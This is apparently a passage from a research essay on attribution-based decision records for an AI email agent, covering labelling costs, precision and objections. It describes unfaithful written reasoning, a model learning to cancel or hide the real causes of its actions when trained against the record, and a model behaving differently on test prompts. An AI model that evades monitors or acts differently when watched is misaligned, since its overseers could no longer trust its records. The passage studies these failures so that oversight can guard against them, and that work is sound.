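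In the second, a false claim that a professor favoured a wrong option led the model to choose it. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into changed and unchanged answers, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the change failed. Li and colleagues would therefore accept using the monitor to flag similar cases, but not presenting the written reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer.

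The email record would need a statement of the same kind. The first two checks could support the link between the cautious head and the agent's choice, but it would still be an assumption that the record helps the reviewer make a better decision. The signed-weight experiments that came closest to testing this assumption used six facts about a house, which are much easier to understand than a list of attention heads.

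### Objections

Cost is the most immediate problem. A researcher can take one to two hours to label a single attribution graph by hand, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026). The paper's automated method uses GPT-5 mini to describe the features and group them by meaning, which costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, with one graph per action, the labels alone would cost between $500 and $6,000 a day, although reusing the feature descriptions would reduce this.

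The automatic labels seem good enough for simple cases. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Patel and colleagues found the intermediate step (Texas) in 97 of 100 graphs. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers already knew about. All these tests used Gemma-2-2B, a small model.

The removals could take far more computation than the labels. Kim and colleagues had to run the model repeatedly for each picture, blocking a different group of heads each time, which would be impractical for every email. A developer could calculate direct contributions for every action, which takes little extra computation, and save the removals for actions where both gross totals are large. The developer should also run removals on a random sample of the other actions, because a feature that other features hold at zero doesn't show up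 in the gross totals.

A second objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The direct contribution of −3.5 is exact for one run, but the +2.9 for removal depends on the engineer's choice of neutral value, and the −2.3 depends on which drafts are in the log. Reporting ranges helps, as does leaving out digits the data can't support. Replacing the numbers with words such as "strong" would probably be worse, because readers disagree about what such words mean.

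The entries and gross totals also depend on how the engineer divides the network, and another transcoder would produce different features. Listing whole heads and MLP layers needs no transcoder but gives a coarser account. When a decision depends on a particular feature, as with the confidential material, the engineer could repeat the analysis with a second set of features. Patel and colleagues ran their method on both transcoder features and raw neurons for the same 100 prompts, so such comparisons are feasible. Removing a whole head gives the same result whichever features the engineer uses to describe it.

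The most serious objection may be that the record could become unreliable if developers train models against it. If a developer rewards the email agent for records that show a strong cautious head, training could enlarge that head's contribution while a later layer learns to cancel it, or it could move the real reasons for sending into the remainder. The same could happen more slowly if the developer used the records only to choose between versions of a model. None of the studies above tested a signed record in either situation, so nobody knows how quickly it would fail.

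Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the records out of training and repeating the checks after every update. A growing remainder would be a warning sign, as would a growing gap between direct contributions and removal effects. Removals should be harder to fool because they measure what the agent does, but a model could still learn to behave differently on test prompts.
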